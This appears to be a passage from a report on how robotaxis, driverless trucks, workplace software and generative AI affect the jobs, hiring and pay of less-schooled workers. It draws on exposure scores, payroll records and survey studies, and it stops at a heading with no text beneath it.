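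San Francisco has more robotaxis, but its drivers have done better. The platforms' median fee there fell from $3.10 a trip to $1.64 over two years, while the median price to passengers stayed at $16.95. Gridwise found that drivers' earnings per quarter rose by 16%. Uber and Lyft may have accepted lower fees to keep drivers while competing with Waymo. If so, they have absorbed part of the loss and could raise their fees again later. Changes in local rules or insurance costs could also have reduced fees, and Gridwise says that its comparison of cities cannot isolate the effect of robotaxis.

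Evidence from passengers is also mixed. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) compared established Uber customers who began using Waymo with those in the same areas who did not. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, Uber trips fell at almost the same rate in both groups, while the Waymo users' total rides rose. This suggests that many Waymo rides were additional. But the sample included only 268 Waymo users, all unusually heavy early adopters, and people whose need for taxis is growing may be more likely to try a new service.

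Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, has said that the company has not eliminated jobs in its established markets (Fortune, 2026). Job counts are a poor test of this claim because most Uber and Lyft drivers are independent contractors. When demand falls, they are not laid off but wait longer between passengers and earn less. Drivers in Atlanta have reported both effects to their union since Waymo launched there in June 2025. The union wants a charge of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride to pay for training and grants for displaced drivers, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026).

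When ride-hailing apps reached American cities, low-earning taxi drivers became more likely to quit the industry, according to *Driving the Gig Economy*, a Census Bureau working paper based on tax records. Low-earning drivers may also be the first to leave if robotaxis spread. The apps also gave people who had lost other jobs a more attractive fallback than driving a taxi. Robotaxis could weaken that fallback without creating a similar one.

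Robotaxis do create some work. GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025) lists remote operation, customer support and fleet maintenance among the new roles. *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026) reports that some former Lyft drivers now clean and service robotaxis.

Data from California allow a rough estimate of how many jobs driverless taxis remove and create. Waymo completed 4.08 million rides there in the third quarter of 2026. If human drivers complete two trips an hour and a full-time job is 500 hours a quarter, those rides would have needed about 4,100 full-time drivers. Remote staff helped the cars 161,824 times, which at five minutes each is 27 full-time jobs. If each of the roughly 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles needs an hour of cleaning and servicing a day, that adds about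 390 jobs. On these figures, the new manual work would replace only about a tenth of the driving. The hours and minutes are guesses, and the estimate leaves out customer support and the time remote staff spend waiting for a call. The net loss is smaller if many of Waymo's passengers would not otherwise have taken a taxi.

Forecasts that robotaxis will fully replace human drivers are much less certain than these early figures. The Rideshare Guy cites an S&P Global projection that robotaxis will match human-driven services in about 2040 or 2041.

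### Truck drivers who leave before the trucks arrive

Driverless trucks are still rare. Aurora, an American developer, hauls freight without drivers on a route of about 1,000 miles between Fort Worth and Phoenix, and expected to have more than 200 trucks by the end of 2026. The United States has about two million drivers of heavy trucks, so the technology must have directly displaced very few of them so far, if any.

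Fear of automation may already have had a larger effect. *End of the Road?* (Salman, 2025) compared licences to drive tractor-trailers in California postcode areas where Waymo introduced its driverless taxis with those in other areas of the same county. After the launch, these licences fell by 0.6 to 1 percentage point as a share of all driving licences. The average share across the state's postcode areas was 2.8%, so this is a surprisingly large drop for a technology that was not yet replacing truck drivers. Waymo chose where to launch, and other changes in those neighbourhoods may explain some of the drop.

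To get around this problem, Salman turned to New York State, which had no robotaxis. He used Facebook data to measure how many friends people in each area had in places where Waymo operated. In areas with one standard deviation (a measure of how much areas varied) more of these ties, the heavy-truck share of new licences was 0.23 percentage points lower, or about 9% of the average share. The effect was larger among young drivers. He found no similar effect on local delivery or bus drivers, whose work includes more than driving, and friendships with people in cities that had no large-scale robotaxi testing made no significant difference. These checks make it more likely that news about self-driving cars influenced people's choice of occupation.

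Salman calculates that the same response across the country would mean about 180,000 fewer drivers, or 9% of two million. That figure is much less reliable than the New York result because it assumes that everyone reacts as New Yorkers did, and because the method measures differences between areas, not a national total. Some people put off trucking in one area may also be replaced by newcomers elsewhere.

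The drivers who remained worked longer hours and earned more. Salman suggests that some were saving in case they lost their jobs, though employers may also have had to pay more to attract drivers. The consequences are less favourable for less-schooled workers outside the trade. Only 12% of the drivers in his national data had a college education, and people without a job are the largest group of entrants to trucking. Someone who avoids the trade now escapes the risk of training for a job that disappears, but may give up years of better pay if driverless trucks spread slowly.

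### An AI aid for taxi drivers

AI can also help drivers rather than replace them. *AI, Skill, and Productivity* (Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2022) studied AI Navi, an app for taxi drivers in Yokohama, Japan, who spend more than half their working time looking for passengers. The app predicts where demand will be high and suggests a route. Its developer offered it free to about 500 drivers in December 2019, and they could choose when to use it.

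Drivers tended to turn to the app when passengers were scarce, so searches took longer on average with it on (15.6 minutes) than with it off (11.7 minutes). To account for this, Kanazawa and colleagues compared searches by the same driver, adjusting for the district and for the hour on each date. As a further check, they used the places where earlier passengers had got out, because drivers switched the app on sooner in unfamiliar districts and the passengers had chosen the destinations. Both methods gave similar results.

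The app shortened searches by about 5% on average. Kanazawa and colleagues ranked drivers by how quickly they had found passengers in the previous two months. The weakest third saved 7.4% and the middle third 6.1%, while the strongest third gained almost nothing. Before the trial, the weakest third took roughly two-thirds longer to find a passenger than the strongest, a difference of 0.51 on the logarithmic scale of the model. The share of this gap that the app closed was:

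(0.074 − 0.002) / 0.51 ≈ 14%

The app saved the weakest drivers just under a minute per search. Drivers spent 58% of their working time searching for passengers, so one who saved 7% on every search would free about 4% of the day and could carry roughly 4% more passengers. These drivers earned a percentage of their fares, and the app did not lead them to shorter, cheaper rides, so their commission would rise by a similar amount.

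Few drivers gained that much, because drivers used the app on only 5% of searches and 61% never tried it. The trial was also too small to show what would happen if every taxi had the app. Drivers might just take passengers from one another, although shorter waits could attract more customers. In the University of Tokyo's *AI narrows the productivity gap* (2025), Yasutora Watanabe, one of the researchers, calls this kind of AI a "deskilling" technology because it reduces the advantage of drivers who already know where to look.

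"Weaker" here refers only to drivers' past performance at finding passengers. The data did not include their age, experience, schooling or literacy. A driver with low literacy could probably follow the screen, however, because it marks the route in green with an arrow and shows likely passengers as red dots.

### Software that assigns, times and rates work

The Yokohama drivers followed about 63% of the suggested routes and faced no penalty for ignoring the rest. Much of the software that directs manual workers leaves them less choice. In a warehouse, a handheld scanner may show a picker the next item and its location, then record the time of each scan. The employer can use those times to calculate how many items each person picks in an hour and how long they pause. Delivery and ride-hailing apps offer each job at a stated price, record whether the worker accepts it, and collect customers'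 ratings. A worker with a low rating can lose future jobs or access to the app. Researchers call this algorithmic management, meaning that software does part of a supervisor's job.

Most of the evidence on how workers experience these technologies comes from Amazon, where the effects of software and robots are hard to separate. In 2021 the Strategic Organizing Center, a union coalition, collected nearly 1,000 responses from employees in an online survey. They said that robots had sped up the work and forced them into fast, repetitive movements, though discontented workers may have been more likely to answer. The *ILR Review* study also examined workers' posts on Reddit, where people in robotic warehouses described the work as physically lighter but more mentally draining. That fits a job with less walking and fewer chances to set one's own pace.

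AI is also being developed to advise warehouse managers. Amazon's Project Eluna, announced together with Blue Jay, is meant to help operations managers decide what to do next. The Bahraini newspaper البلاد, in *بعد دقائق من تشغيله.. مدير في أمازون طلب إيقاف نظام ذكاء اصطناعي* (2026), describes internal Amazon records about AI tools the company was testing to manage warehouse labour. Some managers ignored the recommendations or looked for ways around them, and some asked the company to switch a system off, options that pickers who take instructions from a scanner rarely have.

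Effects on pay depend heavily on the rules a company builds into its software. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) examined a change at Lyft that gave drivers a pay guarantee and clearer information about their earnings. Drivers worked more, and the greater availability of cars led passengers to open the app more often and complete more of the rides they requested. As a result, drivers gained and Lyft's earnings did not fall. According to the paper, legal minimums may work less well if they prevent prices from adjusting. Lyft chose this guarantee itself, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about minimums set by governments.

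Pay per job can also be misleading, because a platform that pays only for completed work doesn't pay for waiting time. Suppose a courier earns $8 per delivery and completes three an hour. If a new rule raises the rate to $10 but attracts so many couriers that each completes only two an hour, hourly pay falls from $24 to $20. Seattle has set minimum pay for deliveries since January 2024, and a courier there benefits only if the higher rate outweighs any extra waiting.

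Platforms can change how drivers are paid as well as how much. Gridwise found that in the robotaxi cities, average incentive payments fell from 41 to 18 cents a trip over two years, while bonuses rose from 50 cents to $1.43. Drivers received more in total from these extras, but a larger share of their income now depends on payments that a platform can change at short notice.

The most serious decision these systems make is to remove a worker from an app. New York City's council overrode the mayor's veto to pass a law requiring platforms to have just cause for doing so, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Waymo Narrows Price Gap With Uber and Lyft*. Workers with low literacy may find this protection hard to use, even if they can follow the app's short instructions, because challenging a removal is likely to mean reading the platform's rules and writing an explanation of what happened.

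## Which jobs of less-schooled workers generative AI can reach

Generative AI mostly handles words and numbers, so among less-schooled workers it reaches clerks, cashiers and customer service workers well before cleaners or cooks. Robots and driverless vehicles, by contrast, compete with people who lift, sort and drive. Researchers use exposure scores to estimate which jobs generative AI can reach, and the results depend a good deal on how they build the scores.

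### How an exposure score works

The best-known scores come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They started from O\*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in about 1,000 occupations. Human raters and the language model GPT-4 separately judged whether AI could at least halve the time each task takes without making the result worse. A task is directly exposed if a chatbot alone could do this. It is exposed with software if someone would first have to build a program around the language model, for example to connect it to a booking system. An occupation's score is:

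exposure = share of tasks directly exposed + ½ × share of tasks exposed with software

Suppose a receptionist has ten tasks. A chatbot alone could speed up four of them, such as drafting emails. It could speed up another four, such as booking appointments, only with extra software. It couldn't speed up the last two, greeting visitors and signing for parcels. Tasks that need extra software count half, so the receptionist's score is 0.4 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.6. A cleaner also has ten tasks, but AI could speed up only one, ordering supplies, and only with extra software. The cleaner's score is 0 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.05.

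A score of 0.6 does not mean that AI could do 60% of the receptionist's job. If every task takes equally long and AI halves the time for the four direct ones, it saves 20% of the working day, or 40% once the software exists. But tasks rarely take equally long. If greeting visitors and signing for parcels fill 60% of the day and the other eight tasks share the rest equally, the score weighted by time is 0.2 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.3.

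The weight of one half is a judgment about how much to count software that nobody has built yet. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed*, argue that no data can settle it. Using the original GPT-4 ratings, they counted 5.5 million American workers in occupations that score above 0.5 if tasks that need such software get no weight, 36.2 million if they get half weight and 74.1 million if they get full weight. The hypothetical receptionist is included in the second total but not the first.

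The ratings also describe the AI of early 2023, though many policy studies still rely on them, according to *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026). In a test the paper describes, three newer models applied the same rules, and the highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work. Different rules may give steadier results. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn* (2026), three models rated the same tasks on another scale, and their average scores were 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1. But models that agree can still share the same mistakes, and few of these ratings come from people who do the jobs.

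### What people use AI for

Other measures start from records of what people do with AI. In March 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published one called observed exposure. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as exposed and it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. Tasks that Claude does automatically get full weight, and tasks that people do with its help get half. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

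If records of Claude's use included three of the receptionist's ten equally long tasks, one automated and two done with its help, observed exposure would be 0.1 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.2, a third of the theoretical score. The gap is often this large in practice. In computing and mathematical occupations, Anthropic puts theoretical exposure at 94% and observed exposure at 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers are also near the top, at 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, dishwashers and bartenders, have an observed exposure of zero.

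Theoretical scores do not measure whether people use AI for a task. Data on observed use do, but they cover only one company's customers and miss work that people do with other AI products. The choice of platform can change the estimate substantially. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) puts the average occupation's exposure at 14.5% using Claude data alone and at 23.6% after averaging in ChatGPT data. Anthropic's measure also assigns zero to any task that the 2023 ratings ruled out, even if people now use Claude for it.

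A more serious problem is that less-schooled workers seldom appear in the records. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI*, report that food preparation workers hold 8.8% of American jobs but account for 0.7% of Claude conversations. Computing and mathematical workers hold 3.4% of jobs and account for 32% of conversations on the consumer version. When Yin and Ogut used each occupation's share of employment instead of its share of conversations, customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers replaced statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries at the top of the exposure ranking. Large occupations move up partly because of their size, so the new ranking is a better guide to where exposed workers are than to how exposed any one of them is.

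The correction also weakens one piece of evidence for observed exposure. Anthropic found that US government forecasts of job growth to 2034 are slightly lower for occupations with higher observed exposure, but found no such link for the theoretical scores. In Yin and Ogut's version, the link shrinks by 45% once the weights match the workforce.

Yin and Ogut conclude that AI usage records capture the help AI gives its current users better than the replacement of workers. If a restaurant installs an AI system to take orders, the cashier who loses hours may never have used a chatbot.

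### Exposure by schooling, pay and sex

Average exposure rises with the schooling a job requires, up to a bachelor's degree. The table shows average scores from Eloundou and colleagues' human raters.

| Schooling the job usually requires | Examples | Average score | Workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school diploma optional | Dishwashers, food preparation workers | 0.06 | 0% |
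| High-school diploma | Hospital orderlies, customer service representatives | 0.16 | 6% |
| Vocational training or associate degree | Electricians, medical assistants | 0.26 | 11% |
| Bachelor's degree | Graphic designers, cost estimators | 0.47 | 35% |
| Master's degree or higher | Lawyers, pharmacists | 0.43 | 26% |

Exposure also rises with workers' own schooling. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) combines ratings from nine language models to rank workers from least to most exposed. Compared with people whose schooling ended when they finished secondary school, graduates rank 25.3 percentile points higher and people who did not finish rank 11.9 points lower. Broad averages can hide exposed jobs, though. The study groups customer service staff with machine operators and people in elementary jobs such as cleaning, and the group as a whole ranks at about the 14th percentile.

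Scores rise with pay too. *Beyond the hype* (Inafuku and Bond-Smith, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center estimate that workers in the most exposed American jobs earn $33 an hour on average, compared with $20 in the least exposed. Using the original ratings, Mouchel and colleagues found that 4.7% of the lowest-paid fifth of workers are in occupations scoring above 0.5, compared with 34.2% of the highest-paid fifth. But *Working with AI* (2025), which scores occupations using 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, found only a weak correlation with pay (0.13, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Sales and administrative support jobs, many of them modestly paid, scored high, as did computing jobs.

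In the most exposed quarter of the American workforce, 37% of workers lack a bachelor's degree, according to *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025). Office and administrative support alone employs 11% of all workers. The share of exposed workers with little schooling is smaller than 37%, because many clerks and customer service representatives have attended college without earning a bachelor's degree, though most cashiers have not attended.

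No exposure study records literacy, but exposure scores vary with the skills a job needs. Eloundou and colleagues found that occupations in which writing matters most scored about 0.47 higher than those in which it matters least, when the occupations needed other basic skills to a similar degree. Workers with low literacy are therefore probably less exposed, on average, than other workers with the same schooling. Some are still exposed, because a sizeable minority of employed adults with weak basic skills do white-collar work.

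Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that 8.5% of employed women in rich countries are in highly exposed jobs, compared with 3.9% of men. In low-income countries, the figure for both sexes together is 0.4%. *Nine Raters, One Index*, however, found practically no difference between women's and men's average exposure. Both results can be true if women do much of the most exposed work, such as secretarial jobs, and much of the least exposed, such as cleaning and care.

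### Lower-income workers in exposed jobs

*On-the-Job Exposure to AI Among Lower-Income Workers* (Kneebone and Holmes, 2025), from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, is the most detailed American study of the subject. It ranks occupations by how much they depend on the activities that generative AI is most likely to aid or replace. The ranking uses 41 broad activities, such as processing information and scheduling, instead of detailed tasks. The top quarter of occupations counts as highly exposed. Because that share is fixed regardless of what AI can do, the study shows who is more exposed than others but not how many jobs will change.

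In this study, lower-income workers are those whose household income is less than 80% of the median for their area and household size. The United States had 48.9 million such workers in 2023, of whom 6.1 million, or about one in eight, were in highly exposed occupations, compared with about one in six of all workers. Half of the exposed lower-income workers did office and administrative support, compared with a third of all exposed workers. These lower-income office workers were typically secretaries, receptionists and office clerks, often in health care or social services, and 21% worked for nonprofit organisations.

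Women made up 62% of exposed lower-income workers and 51% of all lower-income workers. The exposed group also had more schooling and higher median earnings, $28,000 a year compared with $23,000. Cashiers in highly exposed jobs and lower-income households were an exception, earning less than $14,000 a year on average, probably because of part-time hours.

These workers are not the same group as less-schooled workers. The 6.1 million include some accountants and software developers whose household income was low that year, but exclude a receptionist with a high-school diploma whose partner earns a good salary. The figures are most useful for showing who would struggle most after losing a job, because lower-income households have less money to cover retraining or a period without pay (DeRenzis 2026, *If AI is the future of work*).

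Kneebone and Holmes also held seven roundtables and listening sessions in 2025 with 57 people from employers, training organisations, community colleges and nonprofits. Nearly all said their organisations were still learning about generative AI. Some of the organisations already using it had given staff other tasks once AI took over repetitive paperwork. Others had postponed hiring to see whether existing staff could manage with AI, and some had cut positions. Nonprofits often turned to AI because money was short, and several businesses because they could not fill vacancies. The study does not count the jobs involved, so it does not show how common each response was.

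Participants feared the loss of office jobs that are among the better-paid ones open to lower-income workers. Some of these are gateway occupations, through which people move from low-paid to better-paid work, and participants worried that beginners would no longer be able to enter them. They also worried about older workers and about people who go online mainly by phone, which makes many office tasks difficult. They saw benefits for job seekers who are learning English, since AI can translate job advertisements and help them prepare for interviews. But applicants who paste in answers they do not understand may hurt their chances. The sessions brought together organisations that employ or serve lower-income workers, so the study's evidence on the workers' own views is mostly second-hand.

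### What a low score leaves out

A cleaner's score of 0.05 measures only what language models and the software around them could do. Mouchel and colleagues warn against treating low scores in physical, low-paid work as evidence that those jobs are safe from AI. Their index draws on news and research that describe AI in offices far better than AI elsewhere. Kneebone and Holmes leave out robots, and also AI agents, which carry out several steps of a job without a person directing each one.

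Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics*, scored occupations separately for their exposure to robots. They listed 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects and moving over rough ground, and had a language model rate how closely each relates to 52 human abilities. They then weighted the abilities by their importance in each occupation. The table compares the results with an older score for language-model AI. Zero is the average occupation, and one unit is one standard deviation.

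| Type of work | Exposure to robots | Exposure to language-model AI |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 1.12 | −1.33 |
| Transport and moving goods | 1.01 | −0.73 |
| Factory production | 0.98 | −0.80 |
| Cleaning and grounds maintenance | 0.69 | −1.12 |
| Food preparation and serving | 0.22 | −0.77 |
| Health care support | 0.00 | −0.36 |
| Office and administrative support | −0.69 | 0.69 |
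| Sales | −1.00 | 0.62 |

Across all 22 types of work, the rankings for exposure to generative AI and to robots are almost exact opposites, with a correlation of −0.93. Among 774 occupations, forklift operators rank sixth for robot exposure and heavy-truck drivers seventh. Kitchen work and health care support come closest to having low exposure to both technologies, though much of that work pays badly.

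The robot score is much less of a forecast than the language-model scores are. It does not account for what robots cost or whether they can yet do the work, and Sartor and colleagues describe it as an upper bound. Airline pilots and people who sew by hand are both in its top 20. It is good evidence that a low language-model score is a poor guide to whether robots could do a job, but only weak evidence of when they will do it.

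Employers can also cut jobs or hours because their customers have less to spend. Suppose a café makes 30% of its sales to people in office jobs exposed to AI. If a fifth of them lose their jobs and stop coming, sales fall by 6%, and the dishwasher may lose hours despite an exposure score near zero. Industrial robots had this kind of effect in the United States, where most of the local job losses occurred outside factories. The café's sales could also rise if AI makes other services cheaper and customers spend the savings there.

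Less-schooled workers may also face competition from people who lose exposed jobs. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that an occupation may face more pressure than its own exposure score reflects if workers often move between it and highly exposed ones. A receptionist who loses her job may apply to be a home care aide or a shop assistant, since both jobs need little training. Kneebone and Holmes raise the possibility that better-paid workers will also move into lower-paid jobs. Even if AI changes nothing about the work, employers with more applicants can be choosier, and people with low literacy may be at a disadvantage against former office workers who read and write well.

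## Employment and hiring since 2022

Exposure scores estimate which jobs AI could affect. US employment records show that total employment in highly exposed jobs has held up since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the number of young people in them has fallen, especially among those without a degree. The decline is mostly because employers have hired fewer young people for clerical and customer service work. Economists disagree about how much of the decline AI caused.

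### Young workers in payroll records

The most detailed figures come from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows firms that used ADP in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms employ between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. The study sorts occupations into fifths by their exposure to AI, using the GPT-4 ratings from Eloundou and colleagues.

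| Exposure to generative AI | Examples |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | Hand labourers and freight movers, cleaners, forklift operators, dishwashers, home health aides |
| Second fifth | Cashiers, restaurant cooks, waiters, security guards, nursing assistants |
| Middle fifth | Shop salespeople, heavy-truck drivers, taxi drivers, medical assistants |
| Fourth fifth | Shipping clerks, hotel desk clerks, pharmacy technicians, many managers |
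| Highest fifth | Customer service representatives, receptionists, general office clerks, bank tellers, software developers |

Most of the jobs where less-schooled workers are concentrated fall in the two lowest fifths for AI exposure. So do cashiers' jobs, although Kneebone and Holmes classify some cashiers as highly exposed. If software is reducing cashiers' jobs, the study counts those losses in its unexposed comparison group and so understates the difference between the groups.

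There is no sign of widespread job loss. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth. Among workers aged 22 to 25, though, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Setting both groups at 1 in November 2022, the comparison is:

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19% below what it would be had it kept pace with their employment in less exposed jobs. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. There is no comparable shortfall among experienced workers, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed two-fifths of jobs grew by about 10%.

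The 19% is easy to misread as the share of young people who lost their jobs. About half of it comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. The exposed fifths employed 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, so the change for the whole age group was:

0.57 × (−11%) + 0.43 × 10% ≈ −2%

Some young people may have taken different jobs. Suppose 100 of them work as receptionists and 100 in warehouses, and then five who would have become receptionists take warehouse jobs instead. Nobody is out of work, but the shortfall by this measure is about 10%, because 95/105 is about 0.90. Such moves cannot explain the whole shortfall, because young people's employment fell slightly while employment in every older group grew.

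### Fewer hires, little change in base pay

Employment can fall because employers dismiss more people or hire fewer. Since 2022, hiring and departures have both slowed at all ages. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed, but hiring fell more in the most exposed jobs. Suppose a call centre has 100 young representatives, and in a normal year 30 leave and it hires 30. If departures drop to 25 and hiring drops to 18, it ends the year with 93, even though fewer people left than usual.

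The people affected are therefore mostly those who would otherwise have been hired. Workers aged 18 to 21 show a similar pattern, though the sample is smaller and the figures vary more. That result is particularly relevant to people who go straight from school to work, because few full-time workers of that age have a degree.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of Claude conversations to separate occupations in which AI mostly does the task from those in which it mostly helps a person do it. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 10% for each standard deviation of automated use. Use that helps a person had no significant link to employment in this age group, but it was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40. Receptionists are among the most automated occupations, and customer service representatives are too in more recent records.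 The classification is uncertain for jobs like these, because the conversations may come from people who don't hold these jobs but do similar tasks.

Base pay changed far less than employment. Average pay can mislead because a firm that stops hiring beginners has a higher average even if nobody gets a rise, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new recruits. Among stayers, pay after inflation grew more slowly in exposed jobs, for both older and younger workers. Starting pay for young recruits had no clear relationship with exposure. The pay differences in both groups were small compared with an employment gap of roughly 20 percentage points.

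The pay data leave out overtime, bonuses, commissions and tips, so an hourly worker who lost a regular Saturday overtime shift would appear in them with unchanged pay. Employers are also slow to change wages, so the effect on pay may come later.

### Occupations where few workers have degrees

The payroll study groups workers by the share of people in their occupation who have a degree, not by their own schooling. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have a degree, young people's employment fell overall, and AI exposure made little difference. In occupations where fewer than 30% have a degree, employment grew overall, but it fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and rose in the least exposed.

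In these low-degree occupations, the split appears among workers up to age 30, not only those under 26. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experience may protect workers less in jobs that don't require a degree. In five years on the job, a receptionist may learn fewer skills that AI lacks than an engineer would. The finding is based on employment charts, with no estimate of the size of the split.

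Adjusting for schooling also makes the study's main estimate much smaller. In firms observed since 2018, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew by 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees reduces this gap to 9 points, which is only weakly significant. In the larger set of firms observed since 2021, the same adjustment reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

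The adjustment compares exposed occupations with less exposed ones that employ a similar share of graduates. Whether it improves the estimate depends on why schooling matters. Something unrelated to AI may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic. Because exposed occupations employ many graduates, the unadjusted figure would count that damage as an effect of AI, and the adjusted figure of 0.09 would be closer to the truth. But generative AI is especially good at the kind of written, standardised knowledge that formal education teaches. An occupation's share of graduates may then partly measure how much of its work AI can do, and adjusting for it would remove some of AI's effect from the estimate. In that case the unadjusted figure of 0.18 is better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

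The data cannot settle this, partly because few occupations with low exposure to AI employ a similar share of graduates to the highly exposed ones. In the least exposed fifth, no occupation has more than 35% graduates, so none is comparable with software development. The problem is smaller for clerical workers. Few receptionists or cooks are graduates, so a slump in graduate recruitment would not directly explain why employment fell for receptionists and grew for cooks.

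"Few graduates" still does not mean "little schooling", and the losses in exposed low-degree occupations may mostly be among people who started college.

### Individual workers' schooling in survey data

In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Jacob Dominski, Tyler Boes and Yong Suk Lee used the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of about 60,000 American households that records each person's schooling. They measured how much each occupation's exposure to AI grew as the technology advanced from pre-ChatGPT machine learning to the agents of early 2026. They then compared employment in the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2026, adjusting for the age, sex, race, schooling and region of each occupation's workforce.

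The table shows how the number of workers changed in occupations where exposure grew by one standard deviation more than in others. One standard deviation is about the gap between the average office job and the average computing job. Changes this small in log points are close to percentage changes.

| Group | Change in number of workers (log points) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | −1.9 | No |
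| Under 30, no four-year degree | −9.8 | Yes |
| Under 30, four-year degree | −2.9 | No |
| 30 to 49, no four-year degree | −3.1 | No |
| 30 to 49, four-year degree | +4.5 | Yes |

The clearest loss here is among young people without a degree, although much public discussion has been about new graduates. The number of young workers without a degree fell by about 15% in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 2% in the least exposed quarter. The estimate for young graduates is too imprecise to show that they fared differently from non-graduates. Customer service representatives accounted for 35% of the young workers lost from the most exposed quarter, while computing jobs contributed very little to the overall estimate.

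As in the payroll data, much of the result comes from growth in other occupations. Occupations whose exposure rose less than average account for about half of the estimate for young workers without a degree. Registered nurses contribute as much to the estimate as customer service representatives, because their exposure grew little and the number of young nurses without a bachelor's degree increased. If hospitals had hired fewer nurses, the measured loss in exposed jobs would be smaller even with no change in AI.

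Unemployment did not rise among young people in the exposed occupations. The survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so someone who has never worked as a receptionist cannot count as an unemployed receptionist. Dominski and colleagues therefore linked successive interviews with the same people. For every 100 young workers without a degree, about 1.5 fewer entered the more exposed occupations each month, and about 0.8 fewer left, although the fall in departures could be due to chance. Most of the missing entrants would have come from unemployment or from outside the labour force. This supports the payroll evidence that the change is in hiring.

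The estimate for all workers under 30 is about −8% when the comparison ends in 2026, but only −3% to −5% when it ends in 2025. AI agents spread in early 2026, which could explain the difference, but two quarters of survey data are not enough to separate their effect from that of other changes in the same months.

### Why Pew found growth in exposed jobs

*Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center study using the same survey, found that employment had grown in the most exposed occupations. It compared employment in 2017 to 2019 with employment from January 2023 to June 2026, leaving out the pandemic years. Employment grew by an estimated 9.3% in occupations at the top of Pew's exposure scale, which runs from 0 to 3.5, and fell by about 2.6% in those at the bottom. Nearly all the growth at the top was among men, whose employment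 rose by 17.8%, compared with 0.5% for women.

The gap between men and women comes mainly from workers without a degree. *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's* (Adkins, 2026) gives Pew's results by schooling. Each figure is the difference in employment growth associated with one additional point of exposure.

| Schooling | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High-school diploma or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
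| Some college or associate degree | +3.6% | −6.0% |
| Four-year degree or more | +0.8% (not significant) | +0.7% (not significant) |

The first row provides rare evidence about less-schooled workers as a separate group. One point is roughly the difference in score between construction labourers (0.70) and bank tellers (1.64), according to a local news report, *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* (2026).

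Few less-schooled men do highly exposed work, so their percentage gains represent few jobs. For example, if an occupation employs 10,000 less-schooled men and 100,000 less-schooled women, a 10% increase in men's employment adds 1,000 jobs, while a 5% decrease in women's employment removes 5,000. Women without a degree often work as secretaries, receptionists and customer service representatives, so their losses affect many more people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found steeper average declines for young women than for young men.

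Pew's results conflict less with the study by Dominski and colleagues than they seem to. Pew's comparison starts before the pandemic, which destroyed more jobs in restaurants and hotels than in offices. Exposed occupations may have gained some of their lead during those years. Some of the losses among less-schooled women may also date from then, since offices could have cut secretaries in 2021. The growing number of graduates also raises employment in exposed occupations, where many of them work. Dominski and colleagues adjust for workers' schooling and start in 2023, which removes much of both effects. Pew also combines all ages, so gains among older workers can hide a fall among the young.

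### Denmark and the other Nordic countries

Evidence from Denmark is more reassuring. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in late 2023 and 2024, across 11 exposed occupations including office clerks and customer support staff. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours, then compared chatbot users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that didn't. They found that workers saved about 3% of their time, but found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

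The study has the advantage of recording AI use directly. But it mostly covers people who already had jobs, while the American losses came from employers hiring fewer people. Its data also end in 2024, before AI agents were common at work.

Later Nordic research is harder to reconcile with the American results. Dominski and colleagues cite three 2026 studies of Nordic administrative records that found little effect on young workers. Employers there may use AI differently, or wage agreements and training systems may protect beginners. Much of the American decline may also have causes other than AI.

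### Other explanations for the American decline

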